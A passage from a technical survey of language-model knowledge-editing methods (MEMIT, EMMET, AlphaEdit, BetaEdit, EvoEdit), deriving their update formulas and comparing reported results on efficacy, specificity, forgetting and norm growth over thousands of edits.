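When D multiplies a key k, its factors act from right to left. The inverse shrinks the parts of k that lie in directions prominent in the old keys (through K0 K0ᵀ) or shared by many new keys (through K1 K1ᵀ). Multiplying by K1ᵀ takes the dot product of the result with each new key, giving one number per new fact. Multiplying by R then sums the residuals, weighted by these numbers, so every key receives some blend of all the edits.

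As in ROME, Meng and colleagues estimate the average of k kᵀ from Wikipedia text, but they then multiply it by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A set of n old keys would contribute about n times that average, so λ acts as the number of old keys weighed against the new facts. Such a constant cancels in ROME but strongly affects MEMIT. When the team raised λ on GPT-J, specificity and fluency rose steadily while efficacy and generalization fell. The combined score peaked near λ = 10,000.

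### What happens to the two guarantees

Write C = K0 K0ᵀ. For a single new fact with key k*, the MEMIT update is the ROME update multiplied by

q / (a + q), where q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*.

In the worked example for ROME, q was 1.25. With a = 1, the factor is 0.56, so the edited matrix maps (1, 1) to (1, 1.56) instead of (1, 2). The unwanted change at the common key (1, 0) shrinks by the same factor, from 0.2 to 0.11.

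For many facts, let G = K1ᵀC⁻¹K1, which records how much the new keys overlap. The update can then take the form

D = R (aI + G)⁻¹ K1ᵀC⁻¹,

and the edited matrix misses its targets by a R (aI + G)⁻¹. That is zero only if R is zero, which means there was nothing to edit. Preservation fails too, since the preserved keys normally span the whole space. What remains provable is that no other matrix has a lower total penalty.

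Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, describe ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one problem. Both minimize the change on preserved keys, but ROME makes insertion a constraint and MEMIT makes it a penalty. The paper also derives an exact method for batches, called EMMET:

D = R G⁻¹ K1ᵀC⁻¹.

The EMMET update is the MEMIT formula with a = 0, and for a single fact it reduces to ROME. The researchers had hoped that exact insertion would do less damage, but on Llama 2 7B, with batches of 256 edits, EMMET and MEMIT degraded performance on four language tasks about equally. The researchers suggest that hitting the target exactly has little benefit because each key is only an average over random contexts.

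There is a simpler algebraic reason. G is often close to singular, so the team adds 0.1 to each of its diagonal entries before inverting it, which turns EMMET back into MEMIT with a = 0.1. Their tests fit this explanation, since the two methods reached the same peak scores and EMMET needed a larger preservation weight to do so. The experiment therefore compared two settings of one soft method and is weak evidence about exact insertion. Exact insertion is generally impossible for very large batches anyway. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so 10,000 keys cannot be linearly independent, and in general no matrix satisfies all 10,000 equations.

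### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, which causal tracing suggested matter most for recalling facts. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to look for a vector δ that makes the model give the new answer when added to the residual stream after layer 8, at the subject's last token. The target for that position is z = h + δ, where h is the original residual stream vector.

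The editor then works upward from the lowest layer. If L is the last edited layer and h_L the current residual stream there, layer l has to supply

(z − h_L) / (L − l + 1).

Layer 3 has to supply a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8, which has to supply whatever remains. After updating each layer, the editor runs the model again to recompute the keys and the gap.

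This schedule partly makes up for soft insertion. For keys drawn from the same distribution as the Wikipedia sample, the mean of q (with the average of k kᵀ in place of C) equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With λ = 15,000, a key whose q equals that mean gets about 52% of the requested change from one layer. If each of the six layers supplied half of what the schedule requires, without affecting the others, together they would close 77% of the gap. The q values of real subject keys may be far from the mean.

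However, layers affect one another, and we can see the consequence in a network whose residual stream is a single number h. Suppose h starts at 1. Layer 1 adds w₁ ReLU(h) with w₁ = 1, which brings h to 2. Layer 2 adds w₂ ReLU(h − 1) with w₂ = 0.5, which brings h to 2.5. Both keys equal 1. The target is 4.5, so each layer should add 1 more. For simplicity, we assume the insertion is exact.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Key at layer 2 | Final h |
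|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both updates from the original keys | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Layer 1 edited, layer 2 not yet | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Layer 2 edited with its new key | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 4.5 |

Each update in the second row is correct for the key the editor used. But the edit to layer 1 doubles the key at layer 2, and the result overshoots by 1.5. With the new key and the new gap of 0.5, layer 2 needs a change of only 0.25.

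Recomputing doesn't always help. Suppose the key at layer 2 were ReLU(3 − h), which also equals 1 before editing. The edit to layer 1 would switch it off, and h would end at 3 whatever the value of w₂. A real layer has thousands of units and is unlikely to lose its whole key, but some of its units do switch on or off. The layer-by-layer procedure is therefore a heuristic, and the least-squares proof applies to each layer's update only for the keys and targets the editor gave it.

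Meng and colleagues found that editing more of these layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. When Gupta and colleagues confined MEMIT to one layer, it handled batches of up to 4,096 facts on GPT-J, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 256 on Llama 2 7B. For larger batches, editing several layers helped on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but not on Llama 2.

### The original results with 10,000 facts

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" (2022) reports inserting 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. ROME made its edits one at a time, while MEMIT and the fine-tuning baseline inserted all the facts together. Fluency measures the variety of word pairs and triples in generated text, so a low score means the text is repetitive.

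| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

ROME's three scores are close to chance (50%). MEMIT lowered specificity by ten points but barely reduced fluency. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, it reached 97.2% efficacy and 82.2% generalization, while specificity fell from 81.6% to 70.8%.

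The GPT-J run took 7.4 hours, of which the closed-form part accounted for only 0.9. The search for the target vectors took the rest.

These results were far ahead of anything earlier, but they describe a single batch in which the editor knows every fact in advance.

### Gradual and then sudden forgetting

Corrections usually arrive over time, so Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) inserted CounterFact facts one by one into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They retested earlier edits along the way and ran four tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, about every ten edits.

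With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded until a breaking point between 100 and 1,000 edits. Well before that point, specificity fell, earlier edits disappeared and task scores declined. At the breaking point, a single update made the model lose almost everything, including its ability to take further edits. Testing only whether the latest edit succeeded would have missed the gradual decline.

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. In a run of 2,000 single edits, GPT-J broke after about 1,400, and up to then it had forgotten roughly a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. GPT-J's task scores held up until it broke, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it broke.

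The two breaks probably have different causes. The ROME updates that ruined an edited model also ruined an unedited copy, and they moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal updates. Gupta and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation of ROME, but the coding error described in the previous section produces oversized updates of this kind. With MEMIT, the fact being edited when the model broke did no such harm when it was edited first, so the damage must have built up over many edits.

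In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) edited 10,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100 and tested the models on six downstream tasks every 1,000 edits. After MEMIT's last batch, Llama 3 8B scored 49.7% for efficacy, 49.3% for generalization and 51.3% for specificity, again close to chance. Llama 2 7B did better, with 81.0%, 64.7% and 61.0%.

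The team also tracked the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). In Llama 3, the norm rose with every update and ended at more than ten times its original value. Larger weights produce larger outputs, and later layers receive only the sum in the residual stream. Layer 8's share of the combined length of all attention and MLP outputs rose from 1% to almost 40%, and the five edited layers together reached 85%. The other layers still computed the same kinds of things as before, but their outputs had become a small part of the sum.

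### Norm growth, interference and damage at names

Gupta and colleagues believe that this growth causes part of the decline, and tested this by adding a penalty b‖D‖² to MEMIT's objective. The update stays closed-form, with an extra term bI inside the inverse. They suspected that the search for target vectors was a second cause. MEMIT had raised Llama 3's average probability for edited facts to 0.77, compared with 0.49 for facts learned in training. Their second remedy stops the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits.

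| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| With the norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| With both | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The norm penalty restored most of the edits but left the text as repetitive as before, while early stopping restored most of the fluency. Norm growth therefore can't be the only cause of the decline in this model. Its importance also varies between models. On Llama 2, either method alone raised fluency from 443 to about 540, while on GPT-2 XL the norm penalty hardly changed the editing scores.

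Norm growth may partly result from interference between keys. When facts are added one at a time, the formula does not protect the earlier ones. Suppose a layer has a single output, no preference among directions (C = I) and exact insertion. The output should rise by 1 for the key (1, 0) and fall by 1 for the key (0.8, 0.6). Solving for both together gives the update (1, −3), which makes both changes correctly. Solving for the first and then the second gives a total update of (−0.44, −1.08). The second change is still correct, but the output for the first key falls by 0.44 instead of rising by 1. The sequential update is also shorter, with a norm of 1.2 compared with 3.2, so a small norm does not show that earlier edits have survived.

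Experiments with batch size support the same conclusion. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) used MEMIT to insert 1,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B each time, varying the batch size, and counted an edit as successful only if the model generated the new answer. In batches of 1 or 10, every score was zero. In batches of 100, efficacy was 76.2%. Larger batches let K1 K1ᵀ account for more of the overlap between new keys, but they also require fewer updates, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of interference.

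Liu and colleagues made a more targeted comparison in *BetaEdit* by adding the keys of earlier edits to those MEMIT protects. Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, this kept the total weight change smaller and better preserved both the edits and the model's general ability. As controls, they instead doubled λ or protected the keys of randomly chosen subjects. Both controls also reduced the weight change somewhat, but they made the edits notably worse. The results therefore depend on which keys the editor protects as well as how strongly it restrains the update.

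Park and colleagues locate some of the damage at the last tokens of names, such as "ner" in "Donner". They found the largest changes there when they ran an ordinary news paragraph through Llama 3 after MEMIT edits in batches of 100. MEMIT takes its keys from these tokens, and the keys of different names have a large component in common. On prompts about neighboring subjects, this component alone produced a squared change 68% as large as the whole, compared with 28% on the edited prompts.

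This kind of damage can severely harm a model's recall of facts without causing a general collapse. In the same experiment, the model's average score on six general benchmarks fell only from 63.4 to 60.8, but it correctly answered just 28.2% of the neighboring questions it had answered correctly before. SUIT removes the shared component from the keys, restricts the change in values and then applies the AlphaEdit formula. It kept 74.2% of those neighboring answers, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. Since SUIT changes both keys and values, not all of that gain comes from the keys.

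Overlap between keys seems the most likely initial cause of these problems. It lets new edits overwrite old ones and affect unedited names, and the updates then accumulate until the edited layers dominate the residual stream. Overconfident target vectors appear to harm fluency separately. None of these experiments varies all the factors independently, so how much each contributes is still uncertain.

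### Letting the edited model write freely

Many of the scores above compare the probabilities of two fixed answers. Yang and colleagues, whose free-generation tests of single ROME edits appear in the previous section, also ran these tests on MEMIT. They changed one part of the usual test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B.

| Test of a single MEMIT edit | Score |
|---|---|
| Usual test, with the correct earlier tokens supplied | 0.965 |
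| Model continues from its own tokens | 0.929 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 0.886 |
| Model also decides when to stop | 0.461 |

For MEMIT, the length limit hid more failures than the supplied tokens did. The edited model often gave the right name, then repeated it or continued with something false. Task instructions in the prompt helped the model stop and raised the last score to 0.529.

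Sequential editing did much worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, MEMIT's success rate was 0.2% on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and zero on Llama 3 8B, while a fine-tuning baseline scored between 23% and 53% on the same models. MEMIT did best on Llama 3 with all 1,000 edits in one batch, but still scored below 30%. The 98.9% efficacy reported in 2022 came from an older model and an easier test, so it isn't directly comparable with these results. The newer results are more relevant to someone who wants to ask an edited model questions.

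Papers from 2026 use free generation to different degrees. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes it a core metric because one wrong token can change everything after it. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model continue from its own tokens but stops generation at the length of the correct answer, so the larger of the two problems remains. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also limits the length, but it searches the generated text for the old answer as well as the new one. As *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out, such tests examine only the text, so even a perfect score can't establish that the edit replaced the old fact inside the model.

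Specificity is also hard to measure. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions. The model's own answer agreed with the dataset on only 33% of them. When given the correct earlier tokens, the model correctly predicted 40.6% of answer tokens on the questions where it had agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on the rest, so the usual score barely distinguishes facts the model knows from facts it doesn't. They also found that standard specificity scores are only weakly related to λ, which directly controls how strongly MEMIT protects old outputs. They propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, much as neighborhood KL divergence does. This comparison needs no answer key.

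## Keeping edits out of the directions used by stored knowledge (AlphaEdit)

MEMIT penalizes changes to old outputs, so each edit is a compromise between fitting the new facts and preserving the old ones. Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit to remove this compromise. It restricts each edit to directions in key space where the preserved keys have no component, and fits the new facts as well as those directions allow.

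### Building the projection

AlphaEdit starts from K0 K0ᵀ, which for GPT-2 XL is a 6,400 × 6,400 matrix regardless of how many keys the sample contains. This matrix can replace K0 for finding the directions orthogonal to every preserved key. If K0 K0ᵀx = 0 for a vector x, then xᵀK0 K0ᵀx = ‖K0ᵀx‖² = 0, so x is orthogonal to each of those keys.

The eigenvectors of K0 K0ᵀ are mutually orthogonal directions. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the preserved keys along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that no preserved key uses. With those unused directions as the columns of Û, the projection is

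P = Û Ûᵀ.

Applying P twice has the same effect as applying it once.

Fang and colleagues then replace D in MEMIT's objective with D̃P, where D̃ can be any matrix. The penalty on old outputs drops out because D̃P K0 = 0 whatever D̃ is. Two other penalties take its place:

‖(W + D̃P) K1 − V1‖² + β‖D̃P‖² + ‖D̃P Kp‖².

The β term, known as a ridge penalty, keeps the update small. The last term protects facts inserted by earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kp, and this section calls it the history term. Writing D = D̃P and R = V1 − W K1, and setting the derivative with respect to D̃ to zero, gives

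D = R K1ᵀP (Kp Kpᵀ P + K1 K1ᵀ P + βI)⁻¹.

The published formula has β = 1, but *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026), which combines edits from several institutions, uses β = 10, following the released code.

The paper's proof that the inverse exists has a small gap because it treats products such as K1 K1ᵀP as positive semidefinite, though they need not be symmetric. Sugawara and Okada close the gap by noting that, for A = K1 K1ᵀ + Kp Kpᵀ, the matrices A P and P A P have the same nonzero eigenvalues. None of these is negative, so adding β makes every eigenvalue positive.

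For a single new fact with no history, the formula shrinks to

D = r (P k*)ᵀ / (β + ‖P k*‖²).

The edited matrix therefore delivers only the fraction ‖P k*‖² / (β + ‖P k*‖²) of the requested change. As in MEMIT, insertion is a soft constraint, and a key that lies almost entirely in used directions gets almost none of its requested change. In the first section's example, an exact edit at the key (1, 0.01) needed a weight of 100 on the second coordinate. With β = 1, the weight is about 0.01. The output at the unlisted key (0, 1) then changes by only about 0.01, but the edited key's output moves by about 0.0001 instead of the requested 1.

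### The theorem and the inputs it covers

AlphaEdit's theorem is that if P K0 = 0, then (W + D) K0 = W K0. P stands in the middle of the closed form, so one more step is needed before it can act on K0. Because P² = P, the same update can be written as

D = R K1ᵀ (P A P + βI)⁻¹ P,

and then D K0 = 0 follows at once. A sum of such updates also ends in P, so the guarantee holds after any number of edits.

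By the argument in the first section, the guarantee then holds through every later nonlinearity, but only for inputs whose keys lie in the span of K0 at every token position and in every edited layer.

Each independent key added to K0 expands the set of protected inputs but leaves one fewer direction for edits. The usual sample of 100,000 keys normally spans the whole space, so the theorem covers every possible input but leaves no room for any edit.

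### Counting small eigenvalues as zero

To get any room, Fang and colleagues keep the directions whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01. The released code uses 0.02. With such a threshold τ, P K0 is no longer zero and the theorem's equation turns into a bound:

‖D K0‖ ≤ √τ ‖D‖.

The norm here is the Frobenius norm, as in the previous section. The bound follows because P K0 K0ᵀ P has no eigenvalue above τ. It applies to the total of all edits made with the same P, so the limit on the damage grows with the accumulated size of the updates.

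If an update is D = u wᵀ, where u and w are unit vectors and w is an eigenvector of K0 K0ᵀ with eigenvalue 0.01, then ‖D K0‖² = wᵀK0 K0ᵀw = 0.01, so the change in the preserved outputs has norm 0.1. A hundred such updates with the same u and w produce a change of norm 10. If the hundred changes were orthogonal to one another, their sum would have norm 1.

These figures treat K0 K0ᵀ as a sum over keys, but Sugawara and Okada describe the Wikipedia statistic in the released code as an average over samples. If the threshold applies to that average, the typical change for each preserved key after one unit update is 0.1, and the Frobenius norm over 100,000 keys is about 32.

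AlphaEdit's threshold can protect stored outputs less well than MEMIT's penalty. Suppose the average of k kᵀ has eigenvalues 4, 0.015 and 0.0001, and a new key has a component of 1 along each eigenvector. The residual has length 1, MEMIT uses λ = 15,000, and AlphaEdit uses β = 1 and a threshold of 0.02.

| | Weight on direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Share of edit delivered | Typical change per preserved key |
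|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.004 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.041 |

AlphaEdit avoids the first direction completely but treats the other two the same, although the preserved keys use the second far more than the third. For the same amount of editing, it disturbs the preserved outputs about six times as much as MEMIT. In general, MEMIT's penalty for using a direction is λ times the eigenvalue, while AlphaEdit's is β for every direction it keeps. With λ = 15,000 and β = 10, MEMIT gives stronger protection to directions whose average eigenvalue is between about 0.0007 and 0.02.

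This may explain what Liu and colleagues found when they measured knowledge leakage over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero and kept growing, with or without the history term, and it often exceeded MEMIT's. They attribute the model collapses they saw in long runs to the approximate null space. However, as the first section showed, leakage at the edited matrix does not by itself determine how much the model's answers change.

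### The measured gains

Although its guarantee is approximate, AlphaEdit did much better than earlier editors in the original tests. Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100, using the history term.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437 |
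| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 622 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 619 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 | 627 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 | 477 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 598 |

After edits that included one placing Lower Assam in Romania, a model edited with AlphaEdit gave travel directions through Bucharest and its airport, while the same model edited with MEMIT repeated the word "Romania". Llama 3 kept its original scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, but with the other editors its scores were approaching zero by 2,000 edits.

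Specificity still fell by 8 to 22 points. If the guarantee had held for the neighborhood prompts, their answers could not have changed, so these prompts lie at least partly outside what AlphaEdit protects.

Part of AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT could also come from its term for earlier edits rather than from the projection. Fang and colleagues include such a term when they write MEMIT's formula, but they say they used the original code for the baselines, and MEMIT as published in 2022 has no such term. A cleaner test added the projection to MEMIT and two other editors, which improved their editing scores by an average of 28% and their scores on general tasks by an average of 43%.

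### How much the projection contributes

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, examined the projection matrix P. In the layer of Llama 3 8B that they plotted, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in key space exceeded the threshold, so P was almost the identity matrix and left most possible updates nearly unchanged.

They then inserted 975 CounterFact facts in batches of 100, with and without P, for a range of β values. The two versions had nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity over most of that range. Changing β had a much larger effect. At β = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the run and the model collapsed. At 0.0001 their size still spiked sharply, and from 0.001 upward it stayed bounded. Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's robustness comes mainly from the ridge penalty.

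However, once the ridge coefficient β was large enough to prevent the collapse, its exact value mattered little. For β between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama 3 and by 1.6 points on Qwen2.5 7B.

Another pair of results in the same paper suggests that the projection helps somewhat. At β = 0.001, AlphaEdit's specificity on Llama 3 was 74.95. A control with the same ridge and history terms but no projection scored 72.22, with equal efficacy and almost equal generalization. The 2.7-point gap is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.3 that Yang and colleagues found for AlphaEdit when they shuffled the order of the edits, although each figure comes from a single run. A few dozen directions can matter this much because the preserved keys use them most.

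Lowering the threshold τ removed more directions from the edit, which raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization. Storing a new fact also requires some of the directions that old knowledge uses.

Sugawara and Okada found the same trade-off on GPT-2 XL. They split 5,000 facts into ten groups of 500, computed MEMIT updates for each group separately, and merged them, which gave 90.8% efficacy and 64.3% specificity. Projecting the merged update with P raised specificity to 71.9% and lowered efficacy to 82.5%.

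They also compared ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit on the same facts. Both had a specificity of 64.4%, though 26.6% of MEMIT's update by norm lay outside the directions P allows and practically none of AlphaEdit's did. AlphaEdit had higher efficacy, 97.1% compared with 90.8%. In this test, solving the problem inside the allowed directions let more edits succeed with the same damage to neighboring facts, which is a different benefit from the one the theorem guarantees.

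### What remembering earlier edits does

A history term should help earlier edits survive. Liu and colleagues asked why it also protects the model's general abilities, and answered with a theorem about MEMIT-style updates. Let ⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩ be the sum of the products of corresponding entries in updates Dᵢ and Dⱼ. If this sum is nonnegative for every pair, the total weight change after two or more edits has a smaller Frobenius norm with the history term than without it.

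The idea of the proof is visible in the expansion

‖D₁ + … + D_T‖² = Σ ‖D_t‖² + 2 Σ ⟨D_s, D_t⟩,

where the last sum runs over all pairs s < t. Adding the old keys to the inverse steers each new update away from them, which shrinks the overlaps in that sum.

The layer with one output from the previous section shows both the effect and the need for the assumption. Its keys are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and we insert them exactly, in that order. If both outputs should rise by 1, editing without history gives a total update of (1.16, 0.12), with length 1.17, and the first output overshoots to 1.16. Holding the first edit fixed gives (1, 0.33), with length 1.05, and both outputs are correct. But in the previous section's version, the second output should fall by 1, and the two updates made without history have a negative inner product. Holding the first edit fixed then increases the length of the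 total update from 1.2 to 3.2.

The assumption is strong because it requires every pair of updates to have a nonnegative inner product, and two thousand edits form about two million pairs. For two rank-one updates, the inner product is the product of two numbers, one measuring how far the output changes agree and the other how far the row vectors agree. The strict inequality also requires some overlap between keys, because the two formulas give identical updates when there is none. The theorem concerns the size of the weight change, not leakage or behavior. A smaller total update lowers the upper bound on leakage, √τ‖D‖, but the actual leakage also depends on the update's direction.

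Liu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when every edit concerns a different subject and the editor takes the key at the subject's last token. They tested what happens when the key comes from the last token of the prompt instead, often a common word such as "is". On Llama 3, the share of edited prompts on which the new answer ranked first was:

| Where the key is taken | History term | After 300 edits | After 2,000 edits |
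|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | No | 26.3 | 0 |
| End of prompt | Yes | 54.7 | 0 |
| End of subject | No | 79.7 | 0 |
| End of subject | Yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |

Including the history changed the result after 2,000 edits from total failure to near-complete success, but only with subject keys. Liu and colleagues also expect trouble when several edits concern the same subject, because those edits would share a key.

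### BetaEdit

Their repaired method, BetaEdit, restores the preservation penalty that AlphaEdit had dropped. The update is

D = R K1ᵀP (βI + (K1 K1ᵀ + H) P)⁻¹, with H = λK0 K0ᵀ + Kp Kpᵀ.

The projection keeps edits out of the most heavily used directions, and the λ term now penalizes leakage in the others. BetaEdit also recomputes P from H, typically every 1,000 edits, so the projection excludes directions used by earlier edits too.

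Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time and also added a history term to MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact. An edit again counts as successful only if the new answer ranks first.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
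| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

BetaEdit was the only one of the three methods that still worked after 10,000 edits on all three models. On Llama 3 and Qwen3, MEMIT with history kept working for more edits than AlphaEdit, which fits the leakage measurements. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit lasted longer.

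BetaEdit preserved general ability better than neighboring facts. Llama 3 scored 57.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 10,000 edits, compared with 60.1 after 300. But specificity, the share of neighborhood prompts answered correctly, fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% on Llama 3, and from 14.0% to 3.8% on Qwen3. These are net losses of about half of Llama 3's correct answers and nearly three quarters of Qwen3's.

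The repair needed both the leakage penalty and the updated projection on Llama 3 and Qwen3. Without either one, efficacy on CounterFact fell to zero by 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, removing either one lowered efficacy by less than five points, even at 10,000 edits.

In runs of 5,000 edits on Llama 3, setting λ to 0 or 10 led to collapse, while setting it to 10,000 protected old facts well but made new ones harder to insert.

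Liu and colleagues also added the updated projection to MEMIT and two related editors, and all three still worked after 10,000 edits on GPT-J and Llama 3. This suggests that protecting earlier edits more firmly helps a good deal on its own, apart from AlphaEdit's original aim of protecting K0.

### EvoEdit and the shrinking null space

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, had already proposed updating the projection, and after every edit. Once the keys K_t are in place, EvoEdit projects them with the current P and finds an orthonormal basis Q for what remains, ignoring components below a threshold. It then removes those directions:

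P_new = P − Q Qᵀ.

This step takes little computation because it handles only the newest keys. In the paper's timing tests, updating the projection and solving for the edit together took between a quarter and two thirds as long as AlphaEdit's solve.

Lyu and colleagues prove that if the editor ignores no components, the vectors that P maps to zero are exactly the span of all preserved and edited keys. They also bound the error when the threshold discards some components. The bound is the smaller of 1 and a sum with a term for each edit. Two projection matrices never differ by more than 1 in the norm used, so the bound adds no information once the sum reaches 1.

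Capacity is also limited, because each edit with an independent key uses up one direction in each edited layer. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 directions per layer, so exact protection would leave no room after at most 6,400 such edits. Llama 3 8B has 14,336, which leaves several thousand free after 10,000 edits.

The method did well on Llama 3 within that limit. The table gives CounterFact results after 10,000 edits in batches of 100.

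| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 389 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 490 |
| EvoEdit | 98.3 | 91.2 | 63.9 | 614 |

At 2,000 edits, EvoEdit's lead over AlphaEdit was small, with 99.7% efficacy against 98.9% and 70.0% specificity against 67.9%. Updating the projection therefore helps mainly in long runs. Lyu and colleagues also tracked the first 100 facts through a run of 2,000 single edits. By the end, accuracy on the edited prompts had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit.

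AlphaEdit's history term is only a penalty, so later edits can still override it when fitting the new facts outweighs the penalty. EvoEdit removes the old directions from later updates, except for what its threshold allows. The difference in forgetting is therefore unsurprising, but EvoEdit doesn't restore the original guarantee because it still starts from an approximate null space of K0.

### Why AlphaEdit's scores differ so much between papers

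The papers above report efficacy from 0 to nearly 100% for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B. All the runs in the next table include the history term.

| Run | Facts | Batch size | Successive updates | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 975 | 100 | 10 | 99.8 | 73.3 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 98.9 | 67.9 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 66.8 | 51.8 |
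| Liu and colleagues | 300 | 1 | 300 | 97.3 | 19.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Much of the disagreement comes from scoring. A ruined model scores around 50% on the usual CounterFact metrics, which the first three runs use, and zero under Liu and colleagues' stricter rule. AlphaEdit's 51.8% specificity after 10,000 edits is therefore close to a ruined model's score, and part of the gap between the two longest runs, which scored 66.8 and 0, comes from the different metrics. The low specificity after 300 edits also partly reflects the stricter rule, under which even the unedited model scores only about 22%.

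The rest mostly comes from run length, in both facts and updates. The number of facts determines how much the keys overlap, and the number of updates determines how often the editor has to solve without access to later edits. With a batch of 100, the formula can resolve conflicts within the batch, whereas with single edits every conflict has to be handled through the history term. Fang and colleagues made only 20 updates, so their good results are compatible with the collapse after 5,000 single edits.

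Batch size also seems to affect general ability. Fang and colleagues saw no loss on their six tasks after 3,000 edits made in batches. When Lyu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits one at a time, Llama 3's scores fell noticeably on two of those tasks, sentiment classification and paraphrase detection.

Results also vary by model. Under Liu and colleagues' strict rule, with edits applied one at a time, AlphaEdit scored 82.6% on GPT-J after 10,000 edits but zero on Llama 3 after 5,000. The next section covers tests on further architectures and independent runs of 10,000 edits.

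## AlphaEdit on other architectures and over 10,000 edits

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on three models and made at most 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan reran the released code on the same models, then tried five newer ones and runs of up to 10,000 edits.

### Matching scores and incoherent text

The table compares the original CounterFact results with those from the rerun, after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Consistency measures how closely the text the model generates about an edited subject matches reference text that fits the new fact.

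| Model | Run | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rerun | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 | 569 | 3.4 |
| GPT-J | Original | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 619 | 42.1 |
| GPT-J | Rerun | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 | 522 | 15.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 598 | 39.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Rerun | 99.5 | 94.6 | 66.1 | 547 | 2.6 |

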